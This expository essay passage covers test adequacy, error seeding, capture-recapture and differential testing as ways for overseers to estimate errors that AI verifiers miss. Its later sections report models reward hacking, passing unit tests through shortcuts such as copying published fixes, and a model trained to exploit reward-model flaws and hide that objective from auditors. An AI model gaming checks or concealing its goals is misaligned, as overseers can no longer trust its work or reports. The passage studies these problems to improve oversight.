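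Petrović and colleagues read a random sample of 50 of the remaining bugs. They attributed 14 to weak operators and 13 to missing ones, and could find no suitable operator for the other 23. If the sample is representative, about 14% of all the bugs were in this last group, close to the share Just and colleagues found. Some of the 23 were subtle configuration changes, and others were mistakes in a higher-level specification. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing helps assess whether a programmer has implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether it was the right algorithm.

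Better operators recover only some of the missing faults. In *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches*, Kim, Park and Yoo (2023) used a program-repair tool in reverse to introduce faults. They found 14% more couplings with real faults than with one standard mutation tool, but only 3% more than with another. Operators that swap one name for another would probably help too, but they could easily quadruple the number of mutants, according to earlier work cited by Petrović and colleagues.

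The figures of 73% and 70% are also too favourable a guide to an overseer's chances of catching unlisted faults. In both studies, a test written to expose a known fault also killed a mutant. An overseer instead starts with a surviving mutant and writes a test to kill it, and that test may well miss the real fault. In the sorting example, an overseer can kill the mutant that sorts in descending order by adding a test for order, but that test will not expose the program that returns an empty list.

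Just and colleagues came closer to the overseer's position by generating 35,141 test suites automatically. Suites that detected a real fault generally had higher mutation scores than suites that missed it, even when the comparison included only code that both suites ran. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues objected that larger suites kill more mutants and find more faults because they contain more tests. They repeated the comparison on 231 faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when the suites were the same size.

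Researchers disagree on how to interpret this. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) describe "substantial confusion" about whether and how such studies should control for test suite size. Testers kill surviving mutants largely by adding tests, so comparing suites of the same size removes some of the real benefit along with the distortion caused by size.

Papadakis and colleagues found that very high scores were useful. For each suite size, they compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores to randomly chosen suites. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites improved fault detection by an average of 11% for the Java faults and 46% for the C faults. They found no significant improvement for 93 of the Java faults and 9 of the C faults. They also found that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real fault, so the rest mostly added noise to the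 score.

Killing mutants therefore leads testers to faults that nobody listed, at least in code written by people. But an overseer cannot convert a mutation score into an estimate of how many faults remain. A verifier whose tests score 95% may have more real faults than one whose tests score 85%. Developers had also eventually noticed and fixed every fault in these collections, so the studies don't show whether killing mutants leads testers to faults that people would fail to recognise.

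### Test sets that would prove a program correct

In the 1970s, researchers looked for a rule for choosing ideal test sets, which only a correct program could pass. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) describes two properties that John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart required of such a rule. It must be reliable, meaning that a program that passes one approved test set will pass them all. It must also be valid, meaning that for every error in a program, at least one approved test set can reveal it.

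If a rule had both properties, passing one approved set would prove that a program has no errors. Suppose a program passes one approved set but has an error. Because the rule is valid, some other approved set reveals the error. Because the rule is reliable, a program that fails one approved set fails them all, which contradicts its having passed the first.

William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule can produce, for every program, a finite set of tests that the program passes only if it is correct. Suppose a specification requires the output 0 for every whole number x. A program runs a second program for x steps, then returns 1 if the second program has stopped and 0 if it is still running. The first program meets the specification only if the second never stops. If a computable rule could produce such a set of tests, running them would show whether the second program ever stops.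 Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this.

An ideal test set always exists, but the obstacle is finding it. For a faulty program, a single input on which it fails is enough, and a correct program needs no tests. Choosing between these cases requires knowing whether the program is correct, which is what the tests were supposed to establish.

Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin took a more modest approach in 1982. They asked what tests can establish if the correct program belongs to a known set of alternatives. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996), in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, restate their definition. A test set T is adequate for a program P, relative to a set A of alternative programs, if for every program Q in A:

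if P(x) = Q(x) for every x in T, then P and Q behave identically on all inputs.

The tests in T distinguish P from every alternative in A that behaves differently from it. If A contains a correct program and P gives the right output on every test, then P agrees with that correct program on all of T. The two programs must therefore behave identically on every input, so P is correct. This conclusion covers all faults, listed or not, but it depends on A containing a correct program.

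A wrong program can pass tests that are adequate relative to a set of programs A if A contains no correct program. In the sorting example, let P be the program that returns the empty list for every input, and let A contain small variants of P that always return some fixed non-empty list, such as [0] or [1]. A single test, with the empty list as input, distinguishes P from all of these variants, so the test set is adequate relative to A and the mutation score is 100%. P also passes the test, because an empty list sorted is still an empty list, but P is wrong for every other input.

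Mutation testing usually relies on two premises to avoid this. The first is that some sequence of allowed mutations turns P into a correct program. The second is that the coupling effect has no exceptions, so tests that are adequate for single mutations are also adequate for any combination of them. Bergadano and Gunetti point out that if both premises hold, the tests will detect every error in P. The evidence on masking supports something close to the second premise. The faults that came from a wrong algorithm are evidence against the first, unless so many mutations are allowed that they can turn P into almost any program.

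Bergadano and Gunetti doubt that any general-purpose set of alternatives is useful, and instead have the programmer describe one for each problem. Their tool searches this set for a program that agrees with P on all the tests so far but differs from it on some other input. If it finds one, it adds that input to the tests and searches again. When no such program remains, the tests are adequate relative to the whole set. The alternatives need not be small variations of P, and there can be too many to run one by one. The programmer no longer has to list every fault, but still has to know enough about what the program might look like to describe a set that includes a correct version.

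### Machines with a limited number of states

The dependence on an assumed class of programs is easiest to see in machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step, such a machine receives an input, which together with its current state determines its output and next state.

Suppose the specification describes a machine with one button that shows 0 at every press. A faulty machine could count the presses, show 0 for the first k and then show 1 on press k + 1. It needs k + 1 states, one for each count from 0 to k. An overseer who tries a million presses will miss a machine with k = 1,000,000. For any finite set of tests, a faulty machine whose k equals the length of the longest test will pass them all. So no finite test suite is complete, in the sense of always settling whether the machine is correct.

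If the overseer knows that the machine has at most m states, a single test of m presses is complete. The machine starts in one state and each press moves it to the next, so within m presses it must return to a state it has already been in. From then on it only repeats itself, so the first m presses show every output it will ever give.

With more buttons, this takes much more testing. A faulty machine with p buttons can work like a combination lock. It shows 0 until somebody enters a secret code of m button presses, and any wrong press sends it back to the beginning. It needs only m states to record how much of the code has been entered, but there are pᵐ possible codes.

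The overseer can still build a complete suite by trying every sequence of m button presses, restarting the machine before each one. Any state the machine can reach is at most m − 1 presses from the start, and the next press will reveal any wrong output there. No complete suite can be much shorter. The lock produces a wrong output only when the last m presses match its code, and each press completes only one sequence of that length, so covering every possible code takes at least pᵐ presses in total.

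For a machine with two buttons, this means 1,024 sequences if it has up to 10 states, about a million for 20 states and about 1.1 trillion for 40. Each extra state doubles the number of sequences. An ordinary program also has a finite number of states, but a single kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states, so that bound is useless for testing.

*A General Testability Theory* (Rodríguez, Llana and Rabanal, 2013) places such cases in a wider classification. For some kinds of system, a finite suite is complete. For others, finite suites can come as close to completeness as the tester likes without reaching it, or completeness takes infinitely many tests, or no suite is complete. Assumptions about the system rule out some possibilities, which can reduce the number of tests needed from infinite to finite. Rodríguez and colleagues note that testing may never settle whether a machine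 that behaves partly at random is correct, because the machine can run for any length of time without showing a particular behaviour. This applies to language models that choose their words by random sampling, whether they do the work or judge it.

### Faults that the check has selected

The evidence for the coupling effect comes from faults that people made without trying to get past a particular set of mutants. Petrović and colleagues, for instance, included only fixes that a developer had written. But when developers train a capable system against a verifier, wrong answers that the verifier rejects earn no reward and become rarer, while wrong answers it accepts earn the same reward as correct ones. The faults that remain therefore depend on the check.

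In the counting argument, suppose a function has 1,000 possible outputs, so that a random second fault masks the first on a given test with probability 0.1%. The test will almost certainly catch any one such pair of faults. But a search that tries 1,000 random variants has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, and with 5,000 variants the chance rises above 99%. If the search keeps only variants that pass, the test misses every wrong program it keeps, even without any intent to deceive. The 0.1% rate holds for random faults, but it doesn't limit how often the test misses faults that a search has selected.

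Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the model grew stronger. The case fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to notice for other reasons.

The premise that faults are small deviations from correct programs can hold even when the faults are not independent of the tests. GenProg produced a sorting program that returned an empty list. That program was only one deleted statement away from some correct sorting programs, but it survived because GenProg kept whatever passed the tests.

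The premise of small deviations fails when a system writes a program from scratch with an unsuitable algorithm, or adds something that no mutation operator would add. For example, a sorting program could contain one extra line that returns any list beginning with 7, 1, 9 unsorted. The change is tiny, but the usual operators don't add special cases, and random tests would almost never include such a list. People already produce both kinds of fault. The study by Just and colleagues includes 37 algorithmic faults and seven pieces of extra code. A system that writes whole programs in an unfamiliar style seems likely to produce more algorithmic faults.

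Independence is the more fragile of the two premises, because any training against the check undermines it, however small the faults are. An overseer can restore some independence by choosing new tests after training has ended and never using them as a reward. This helps against a program that has adapted to particular test inputs, but not if the new tests rest on the same idea of what counts as an error.

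A test suite that is complete for machines with up to m states will catch every faulty machine within that limit, whether the fault came from a typing error or from a long search for something that passes. Such a suite therefore does not need faults to be independent of the tests. A faulty machine can pass only if it has more than m states. The guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that the machine is within the limit, and the test results cannot confirm this, because a larger faulty machine that has not yet failed looks the same as a correct one.

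But an overseer can sometimes ensure that the assumption holds. Suppose the overseer accepts a program for sorting ten numbers only if it is a fixed list of instructions, each of which compares the numbers in two given places and swaps them if the larger one comes first. Even someone who has no idea why the instructions would sort anything can easily check that a program has this form. Such a program cannot lose numbers or introduce new ones, because it only swaps them.

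For programs of this form, testing every list of ten zeros and ones is enough. To see why, suppose the program fails on some list and leaves a larger number b before a smaller number a. If we replace every number in the original list that is at most a with 0, and every other number with 1, each comparison still puts the smaller value first. The output is therefore the same as before, with each number replaced by its 0 or 1. The 1 that replaced b comes before the 0 that replaced a, so the list of zeros and ones exposes the fault too.

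There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists of ten zeros and ones, compared with 3,628,800 possible orders of ten different numbers. If a program only compares pairs of positions fixed in advance and swaps entries that are out of order, then sorting all 1,024 lists correctly guarantees that it sorts every list of ten numbers correctly. This holds even if a capable system searched for a program that would pass the tests without sorting. To get this guarantee, the overseer must reject every program that does not fit this form, including ordinary insertion sort, whose next comparison depends on the result of the last one.

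## Seeded errors and estimates of what remains undetected

A finite set of tests can't completely cover most work, but an overseer may still want to estimate how many errors have got past the verifier. One way to do this is with seeded errors. Vallée notes in *Reliability growth models* (2012) that Harlan Mills proposed a model based on them for computer programs in 1972.

### Mills's estimator

Suppose the overseer plants S errors in a batch of work. The verifier finds s of them, along with n native errors, meaning errors that the work already contained. If seeded and native errors are equally easy to find, the verifier has found about the same share of each. With N for the total number of native errors,

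n / N ≈ s / S, so N ≈ n · S / s.

For example, if the overseer plants 20 errors and the verifier finds 16 of them along with 8 native ones, the estimated total is 8 × 20/16 = 10 native errors, so about 2 remain undetected.

A tutorial, GeeksforGeeks' *Mills’ Error Seeding Model*, treats the errors found as a random draw from all the errors, seeded and native. If the verifier finds r errors altogether, the number of seeded ones among them follows a hypergeometric distribution:

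P(s seeded among r found) = C(S, s) · C(N, r − s) / C(N + S, r),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Mills's formula picks the N for which seeded errors make up the same share of the draw as of the whole. In the example, 16 of the 24 errors found are seeded, which is two thirds. With N = 10, 20 of all 30 errors are seeded, which is also two thirds.

Twenty seeds give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. With 16 caught, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 56% to 94%. The 8 native errors the verifier found could therefore be part of a total of about 8 to 14, even before allowing for chance in which native errors it found.

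Narrowing this range takes more seeds, because running the verifier again on the same ones doesn't help much. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran several versions of an AI code-review process three times each on the same eight cases with planted defects. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If all 24 runs were independent, chance would produce such a large difference only 1.7% of the time. But a version usually found a given defect in all three runs or in none, so the runs were not independent. When Kwon repeated the calculation with the eight cases as the units, the figure rose to 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold.

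A worse problem arises when the verifier finds no native errors. Because the formula multiplies by n, the estimate is zero however many errors there are. Suppose a sorting program returns the empty list for each of 1,000 non-empty inputs, and the overseer adds 20 outputs in which two numbers have swapped places. The order-only verifier catches all 20 seeds and accepts everything else. The estimate is 0 × 20/20 = 0 native errors, although all 1,000 of the program's outputs are wrong.

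### Planted errors compared with natural ones

The sorting example is an extreme failure of the premise that seeded and native errors are equally easy to find. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) measures how far the premise fails in a more realistic case. It audits the confidence score of a system that answers plain-language questions by writing database queries. The score combines several checks and determines whether the system shows an answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it.

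Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in answers that a language model had graded as correct. They also scored the original answers again for comparison.

| Planted error | Withheld with the error | Withheld without it |
|---|---|---|
| Query uses a table that doesn't exist | 100% | 35% |
| Query joins tables on columns that don't match | 100% | 37% |
| Placeholder such as −1 treated as a real value | 100% | 40% |
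| Wrong number in the written answer | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong time window | 90% | 42% |
| Wrong aggregate, such as a total for an average | 75% | 38% |
| Intent of the question reversed | 75% | 33% |
| Part of the answer missing | 70% | 33% |

Deterministic checks, written in ordinary program code, look for the first four kinds of error and caught all of them. For the other four kinds, the system relies on a language model as judge, and the system withheld 70% to 90% of the answers containing them. Some of this success was luck, because the system had already withheld more than a third of the answers when nothing was wrong with them. Of the 301 answers it would otherwise have shown, it withheld 264 (88%) once they contained a planted error.

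The system was much worse at catching its own mistakes than planted errors. It produced 410 wrong answers to questions from a public benchmark and withheld 43.7% of them, but it also withheld 35.7% of its correct answers. If it would have withheld 35.7% of the wrong answers anyway, for reasons unrelated to their errors, then the errors led it to withhold only about 12% of the rest (8 of every 64). The comparable figure for planted errors is 88%.

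The most likely reason is that the planted errors were the kinds the checks look for, and most of the natural ones weren't. For instance, the model rarely invented a table. According to Venkat and Anjali, the dangerous failure in such systems is a valid query that answers a different question from the one asked. In their made-up example, a query counts the sites whose location column names a certain state. It returns 2 instead of 213 because staff stopped filling in that column years ago. The table and the column both exist, and the arithmetic is correct.

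This kind of mismatch has a large effect on Mills's estimate. In the earlier example, the verifier caught 80% of the seeds and 8 native errors, so the estimate was that 2 native errors remained. If the verifier catches only 43.7% of native errors, the total is 8/0.437, or about 18, so about 10 remain.

The exact 43.7% figure depends on the language model that graded the answers. When Venkat and Anjali regraded them with a rebuilt grader, the share marked correct rose from 72.9% to 82.6%. Two people also graded ten answers from another benchmark and agreed with the model on all of them, but ten is too few to estimate the model's error rate.

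False alarms can also inflate the estimate, because n should include only real errors. The system withheld about 180 wrong answers and about 390 correct ones. Counting every withheld answer as a native error would make n, and therefore the estimate, about three times too large.

The catch rate also depends on who writes the seeds and how hard they try. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a test in which AI systems reviewed ten psychology papers with planted errors. The first batch of errors was so basic that the systems caught nearly all of them. Litvak then made subtler ones, partly by deleting text, until there were 100 errors in 62 categories. The best system caught 71 of these and the worst 30. The papers' native errors were the same throughout, so Mills's formula would have given a much lower estimate with the first batch than with the last.

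Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 seeded errors. The other seven were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged it. This fits the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that models reviewing a list detect wrong entries far more often than missing ones.

An overseer can allow for such differences by applying the formula to each category separately and adding up the results:

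N ≈ n₁·S₁/s₁ + n₂·S₂/s₂ + …

If the verifier catches only 10% of the seeds in a category, each native error it finds there counts as ten. Litvak suggests a similar correction to work out which errors are common in real papers, but points out that it fails for errors that no system can catch. The verifier then finds no native errors and no seeds, so n and s are both zero, and 0/0 could be any number. The method also can't estimate the errors in a category that nobody thought to seed.

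Litvak's benchmark could not have produced an estimate of the errors already in the papers. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, but nobody checked how many of its comments about unplanted problems were correct.

### Faults that the searchers did not choose

Seeded errors can include faults the overseer did not think of if someone else chooses them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a blind auditing game at the AI company Anthropic. A red team trained a language model with a hidden defect. Four blue teams then examined the model without knowing what the defect was, and the red team graded their reports.

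The defect concerned reward models, which imitate human ratings and supply the reward when developers train language models. The red team invented 52 faults in reward models, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. It trained the language model on fictional documents describing these faults, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The language model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones described in news articles in its instructions. This suggested that it had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The red team also trained it to hide this objective when asked about it.

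Three blue teams had access to the training data and were allowed to use the model's internal parameters. All three found the objective:

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 31 |
| 3 | Training data; used the model only through prompts | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Not found after more than 70 |

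The first two teams found the fictional documents by using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The third team prompted the model to complete its private notes about what it should not mention. The model's answers contained suspicious phrases, such as a reference to an Oxford study. The team was about to look these up in the training data when another search led it to the documents. The fourth team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours that followed from the objective.

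The game is good evidence that auditors can find a fault they had not listed in advance. It also shows the benefit of having somebody who knows the answer. In a real audit, nobody could have told the fourth team that it had missed the objective, and 70 hours without a discovery might have looked reassuring.

A single defect and four teams are far too few to estimate a catch rate, and planted defects can leave traces that natural ones would not. About one in 10,000 of the documents in the training data described the invented faults openly. The third team's other search succeeded because the fictional documents reused the name "Carlos Mendoza", and Marks and colleagues regard this reuse as an artefact of how they produced the documents. An objective that arose gradually from ordinary training might leave nothing so easy to search for. But the model was also trained to hide its objective, which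 may have made this defect harder to find than a natural one.

The red team still had to think up the faults. A stronger model could write them instead. Planted faults can also give monitors a reason to stay alert.

### Two reviewers instead of seeds

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and then making a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch is roughly the share of all the lake's fish that they marked. An overseer can use this method, called capture–recapture, without planting errors or listing kinds of fault.

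Suppose two reviewers examine the same work independently. The first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The first reviewer's 20 errors can play the part of seeds. The second reviewer found 12 of them, or 60%, so the second reviewer's 15 errors are probably about 60% of the total. In general,

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and m is the number that both found. Here N is 20 × 15/12 = 25. The two reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different errors between them, so about 2 remain.

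All the errors in this calculation are native, which removes the doubt about whether seeds resemble them. But the formula assumes that one reviewer is no more likely to find an error if the other has found it. This is false if some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 40 errors, and each reviewer finds 90% of the 20 easy ones and 10% of the 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, and 16.4 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 20 × 20/16.4, or about 24.4. Together the reviewers have found 23.6 different errors, so the estimate implies that fewer than one remains, when about 16 do.

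Litvak's results show how strong this effect can be. Given how many errors each of the eleven systems caught, the chance that all of them would miss a particular error would be about 1 in 6,500 if they missed errors independently. They would then be expected to all miss 0.015 errors out of 100, but they all missed the same seven. Several of the systems were versions of the same model, which probably made their results more alike, but uneven difficulty alone could produce a gap of this kind.

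The estimate of undetected errors can also be too high. If one reviewer looks only for statistical mistakes and the other only for missing information, they will find few of the same errors, which raises the estimate. Overestimating is safer for an overseer than underestimating, though it could lead to a lot of unnecessary checking.

### How often new kinds of failure appear

An overseer may care less about the number of errors than about whether there are kinds of error that nobody has seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind. It is

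U ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is now the number of failures observed and f₁ is the number of singletons, meaning kinds that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose a verifier has rejected 1,000 outputs. The overseer sorts these failures into kinds and finds that 12 kinds contain only one failure each. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This estimate comes from treating each of the 1,000 failures in turn as if it were the next one, and checking whether the other 999 include one of the same kind. Only the 12 failures that are the only one of their kind have no match.

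A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds nobody has seen. If f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, the number of unseen kinds is about f₁²/(2f₂). With 12 kinds seen once and 8 seen twice, that is 144/16 = 9. These nine or so kinds would together account for about 1.2% of future failures. Neither formula shows what the unseen kinds are or how serious they might be.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied both formulas to fuzzers, which test a program by running it on enormous numbers of generated inputs. Ecologists use the same formulas to estimate the number of insect species in a forest from a sample. Böhme treated each input as an insect and the path it took through the program's code as its species. An input that crashed the program counted as a different species from one that took the same path without crashing.

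This gives an estimate even if nothing has failed. In one test of an image-processing program, the fuzzer produced 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours without causing a crash, and 447 paths occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447/63,600,000, or 1 in 142,000. Since a first crash would count as a new species, the estimated chance of a crash was no higher than that. After 24 hours, the figure had fallen to about 1 in 1.3 million.

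The estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. Böhme's figures imply a total of about 6,370 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The first estimate was well above the later ones, and the second was below the number of paths the fuzzer eventually found. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes to test how reliable such estimates are, so the question was evidently still open seven years later.

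A more basic limit is that the estimate covers only detected failures. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) explains that a fuzzer may trigger a security flaw without anyone recognising it, and that the statistical guarantee then doesn't apply to that flaw. The order-only verifier could reject a million unsorted lists, and the sample of failures would still contain no empty lists, because the verifier accepts them. To learn about wrong work that the verifier accepts, the overseer needs failures from another source, such as a hand-checked random sample of accepted outputs.

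Böhme adds that the guarantee covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate. If a phone app fails only when the battery is low and the fuzzer can't imitate a low battery, no amount of fuzzing will reveal the failure, and the estimate won't account for it.

The result also depends on how finely the overseer divides failures into kinds. If the overseer files all 1,000 rejected outputs under "wrong order", there is one kind and no singletons, so the estimated chance of something new is zero. Dividing the outputs by the path they took through the code avoids this, because a tool can do it without anyone having to predict what might go wrong. But two different faults on the same path would still count as one kind unless they were distinguished in some other way.

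Finally, the simple version of the theory assumes that failures come from a stable source. Böhme's fuzzer broke this assumption because it built new inputs from earlier ones that had reached new code. After ten minutes, it had run 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's formula predicted that it would reach 71.7% after fifteen minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Most of the other predictions were within one percentage point, so the theory can tolerate some adaptation, but it did not predict this jump.

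### When the model that makes the errors changes

A model also changes during training, and it may change in whatever way gets past the verifier. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that no fixed verifier can stay effective as the model it trains becomes more capable. People can't state everything they want in advance, so every verifier only approximates what they want. Training then rewards the model for exploiting the difference, which a more capable model is better at finding.

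The Qwen Team supports this with an experiment in which they trained a model to repair real software, using unit tests as the reward. The tests checked only the finished repair, so the model could also pass through shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. The researchers trained one version with just the tests and another with an added monitor that penalised suspicious actions. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

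| Result | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a known shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests after a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The version without the monitor had the higher pass rate on the tests. Late in its training, that pass rate stayed high, but the rate at which it succeeded without shortcuts fell sharply. An estimate of the verifier's error rate made early in training would therefore have been far too low by the end.

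The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the monitor that penalised shortcuts during training also counted them afterwards, so the 0.6% excludes any new shortcuts it did not detect. Second, a repair copied from the published fix may be correct, so the experiment shows that the model increasingly passed in ways the researchers wanted to forbid, but not that it produced more wrong repairs.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) looked directly for growth in wrong work that earns a reward, and found none. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, basing the reward on each task's original tests, about three per task. Zhang then used a larger set of about a hundred tests per task to identify which rewarded programs were faulty.

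Over 400 training steps, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Before training, Zhang had estimated it at 15.3% from 16 sample answers per task. The samples also predicted fairly well which tasks would have the most such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean the same order). In this case, the source was stable enough that an estimate made before training remained accurate.

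Not all of these programs were actually wrong, because the larger set had faults of its own. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases under written rules and concluded that the program was wrong in 47.6% of them. Even so, the model scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks than one Zhang had trained with the larger set.

The likely explanation is that training hadn't taught the model to exploit the tests. Untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes on most of the tasks Zhang examined, and the weak tests didn't catch them. To see whether growth would appear later, Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found none. This is fairly strong evidence against growth in one of them, but the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points in the other.

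These results are compatible with the Qwen Team's. Zhang's models wrote short functions and had few ways to cheat, while the Qwen Team's model could search the internet, read a project's history and alter files. Zhang also limits the conclusion to small models and short tasks. An overseer of a capable AI agent is much closer to the Qwen Team's situation, and should expect an old estimate to become unreliable after further training. But Zhang's study is a good reason not to assume that cheating will grow whenever a verifier has gaps.

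The practical response is to draw a new sample whenever the model changes. The Qwen Team did something similar during training. At regular intervals, an AI reviewer read some of the model's recent attempts, looked for new shortcuts and added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. This can reveal shortcuts that nobody listed at the start. It doesn't estimate how many others remain, because the team deliberately chose attempts that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the reviewer could overlook a shortcut.

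New samples won't help much if the overseer can no longer recognise the errors in them. In an exploratory part of the study, Zhang asked two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to judge programs that had passed the original tests by reading them. Zhang scored each judge by how often it rated a correct program above a faulty one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges scored 0.89 and 0.79 on the small model's programs, but only 0.62 and 0.64 on their own. They did about as badly on each other's programs, which suggests the low scores came from errors that were hard to see rather than from favouring their own work. The evidence is limited to two judges and one set of tasks, but it implies that testing a verifier on seeds taken from a weak model's mistakes could make it look far better than it is at catching a strong model's mistakes.

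The earlier bound of 1% from 300 hand-checked outputs has the same problem, because it covers only errors the overseer would recognise. If the overseer recognises only one wrong output in four, the true error rate could be as high as 4%.

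## Reference checkers and comparisons that need no answer key

An overseer who cannot tell whether a piece of work is wrong can still notice that two verifiers disagree about it. In differential testing, the tester looks for such disagreements by running two or more comparable programs on the same inputs, then examines every case where their results differ.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker Digital tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. A generator produced random C programs, several compilers processed each one, and any difference in the results pointed to a possible bug. This method avoids the tedious work of determining by hand what each program should print, and a machine can compare millions of printouts.

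McKeeman warns that two different results can both be correct, because the C standard leaves some behaviour open. This is less of a problem for verifiers, which only accept or reject. If the specification settles whether a piece of work is correct and two verifiers disagree about it, exactly one of them is wrong.

### What disagreement and agreement reveal

Suppose the overseer asks another author for a second verifier of sorted lists. This author also thinks of sorting purely as a matter of order, but writes a verifier that sorts the input itself with insertion sort and accepts the fast program's output only if the two lists are identical. Given the input [3, 1, 2] and the output [], the order-only verifier accepts and the re-sorting verifier rejects, because [] is not [1, 2, 3]. Neither author had listed lost numbers as a fault. The disagreement brings the case to the overseer's attention,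 and the overseer can see at once which verdict is wrong. (Running two independently written proof checkers on the same proof applies the same idea.)

A disagreement can also expose a fault in the reference. If the re-sorting verifier treated numbers as text, it would put 10 before 9, because the character "1" comes before "9". It would reject the correct output [9, 10], which the order-only verifier accepts. An overseer who always trusted the reference would wrongly blame the order-only verifier.

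Suppose the other author instead writes a verifier that compares every number with all the later ones and rejects the output if any later number is smaller. The code is different, but it enforces the same single clause, so it agrees with the order-only verifier about every possible output, including an empty list, which both accept.

In general, let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of cases that two verifiers judge wrongly, and let b be the share that both judge wrongly. When both are wrong about a case, they give the same verdict, so the share of cases on which they disagree is

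d = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

It follows that e₁ + e₂ is at least d. If two verifiers disagree on 10% of cases, at least one of them is wrong on 5% or more. But a low d puts no upper limit on the errors, because two verifiers that make the same mistakes never disagree. Differential testing can therefore find unlisted faults and put a lower limit on the errors, but it can't show that errors are few unless the overseer also knows something about b.

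The disagreements are still a good place to look for false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most of the answers verifiers disagreed about were wrong.

### Why independent authors make the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped that b would be close to zero if the programmers worked separately. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. Some engineers also proposed testing software for critical systems cheaply by writing two versions, running them on huge numbers of cases, and assuming the output is correct wherever they agree.

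In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. A 28th version, which had gone through several million tests in an earlier project, supplied the correct results.

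The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, we would expect only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether the angle between three points was zero, but forgot that the points also lie on a straight line if it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. In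 their preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

Coincident errors are an even bigger problem for verifiers, because two verifiers that are wrong about the same piece of work always agree, so comparing them would not expose the error. Each launch program produced 241 results per test, so two programs could fail on the same test in different ways, and comparing them would expose the failure.

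The experiment covered one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages yielded 48 versions that passed the initial 200 tests. At least two versions failed on 429 of the million further tests, whereas about 115 such tests would be expected if the versions failed independently.

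The specification asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Different agent systems often produced programs with the same failures. Among pairs of versions from different systems in which both versions had failures, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

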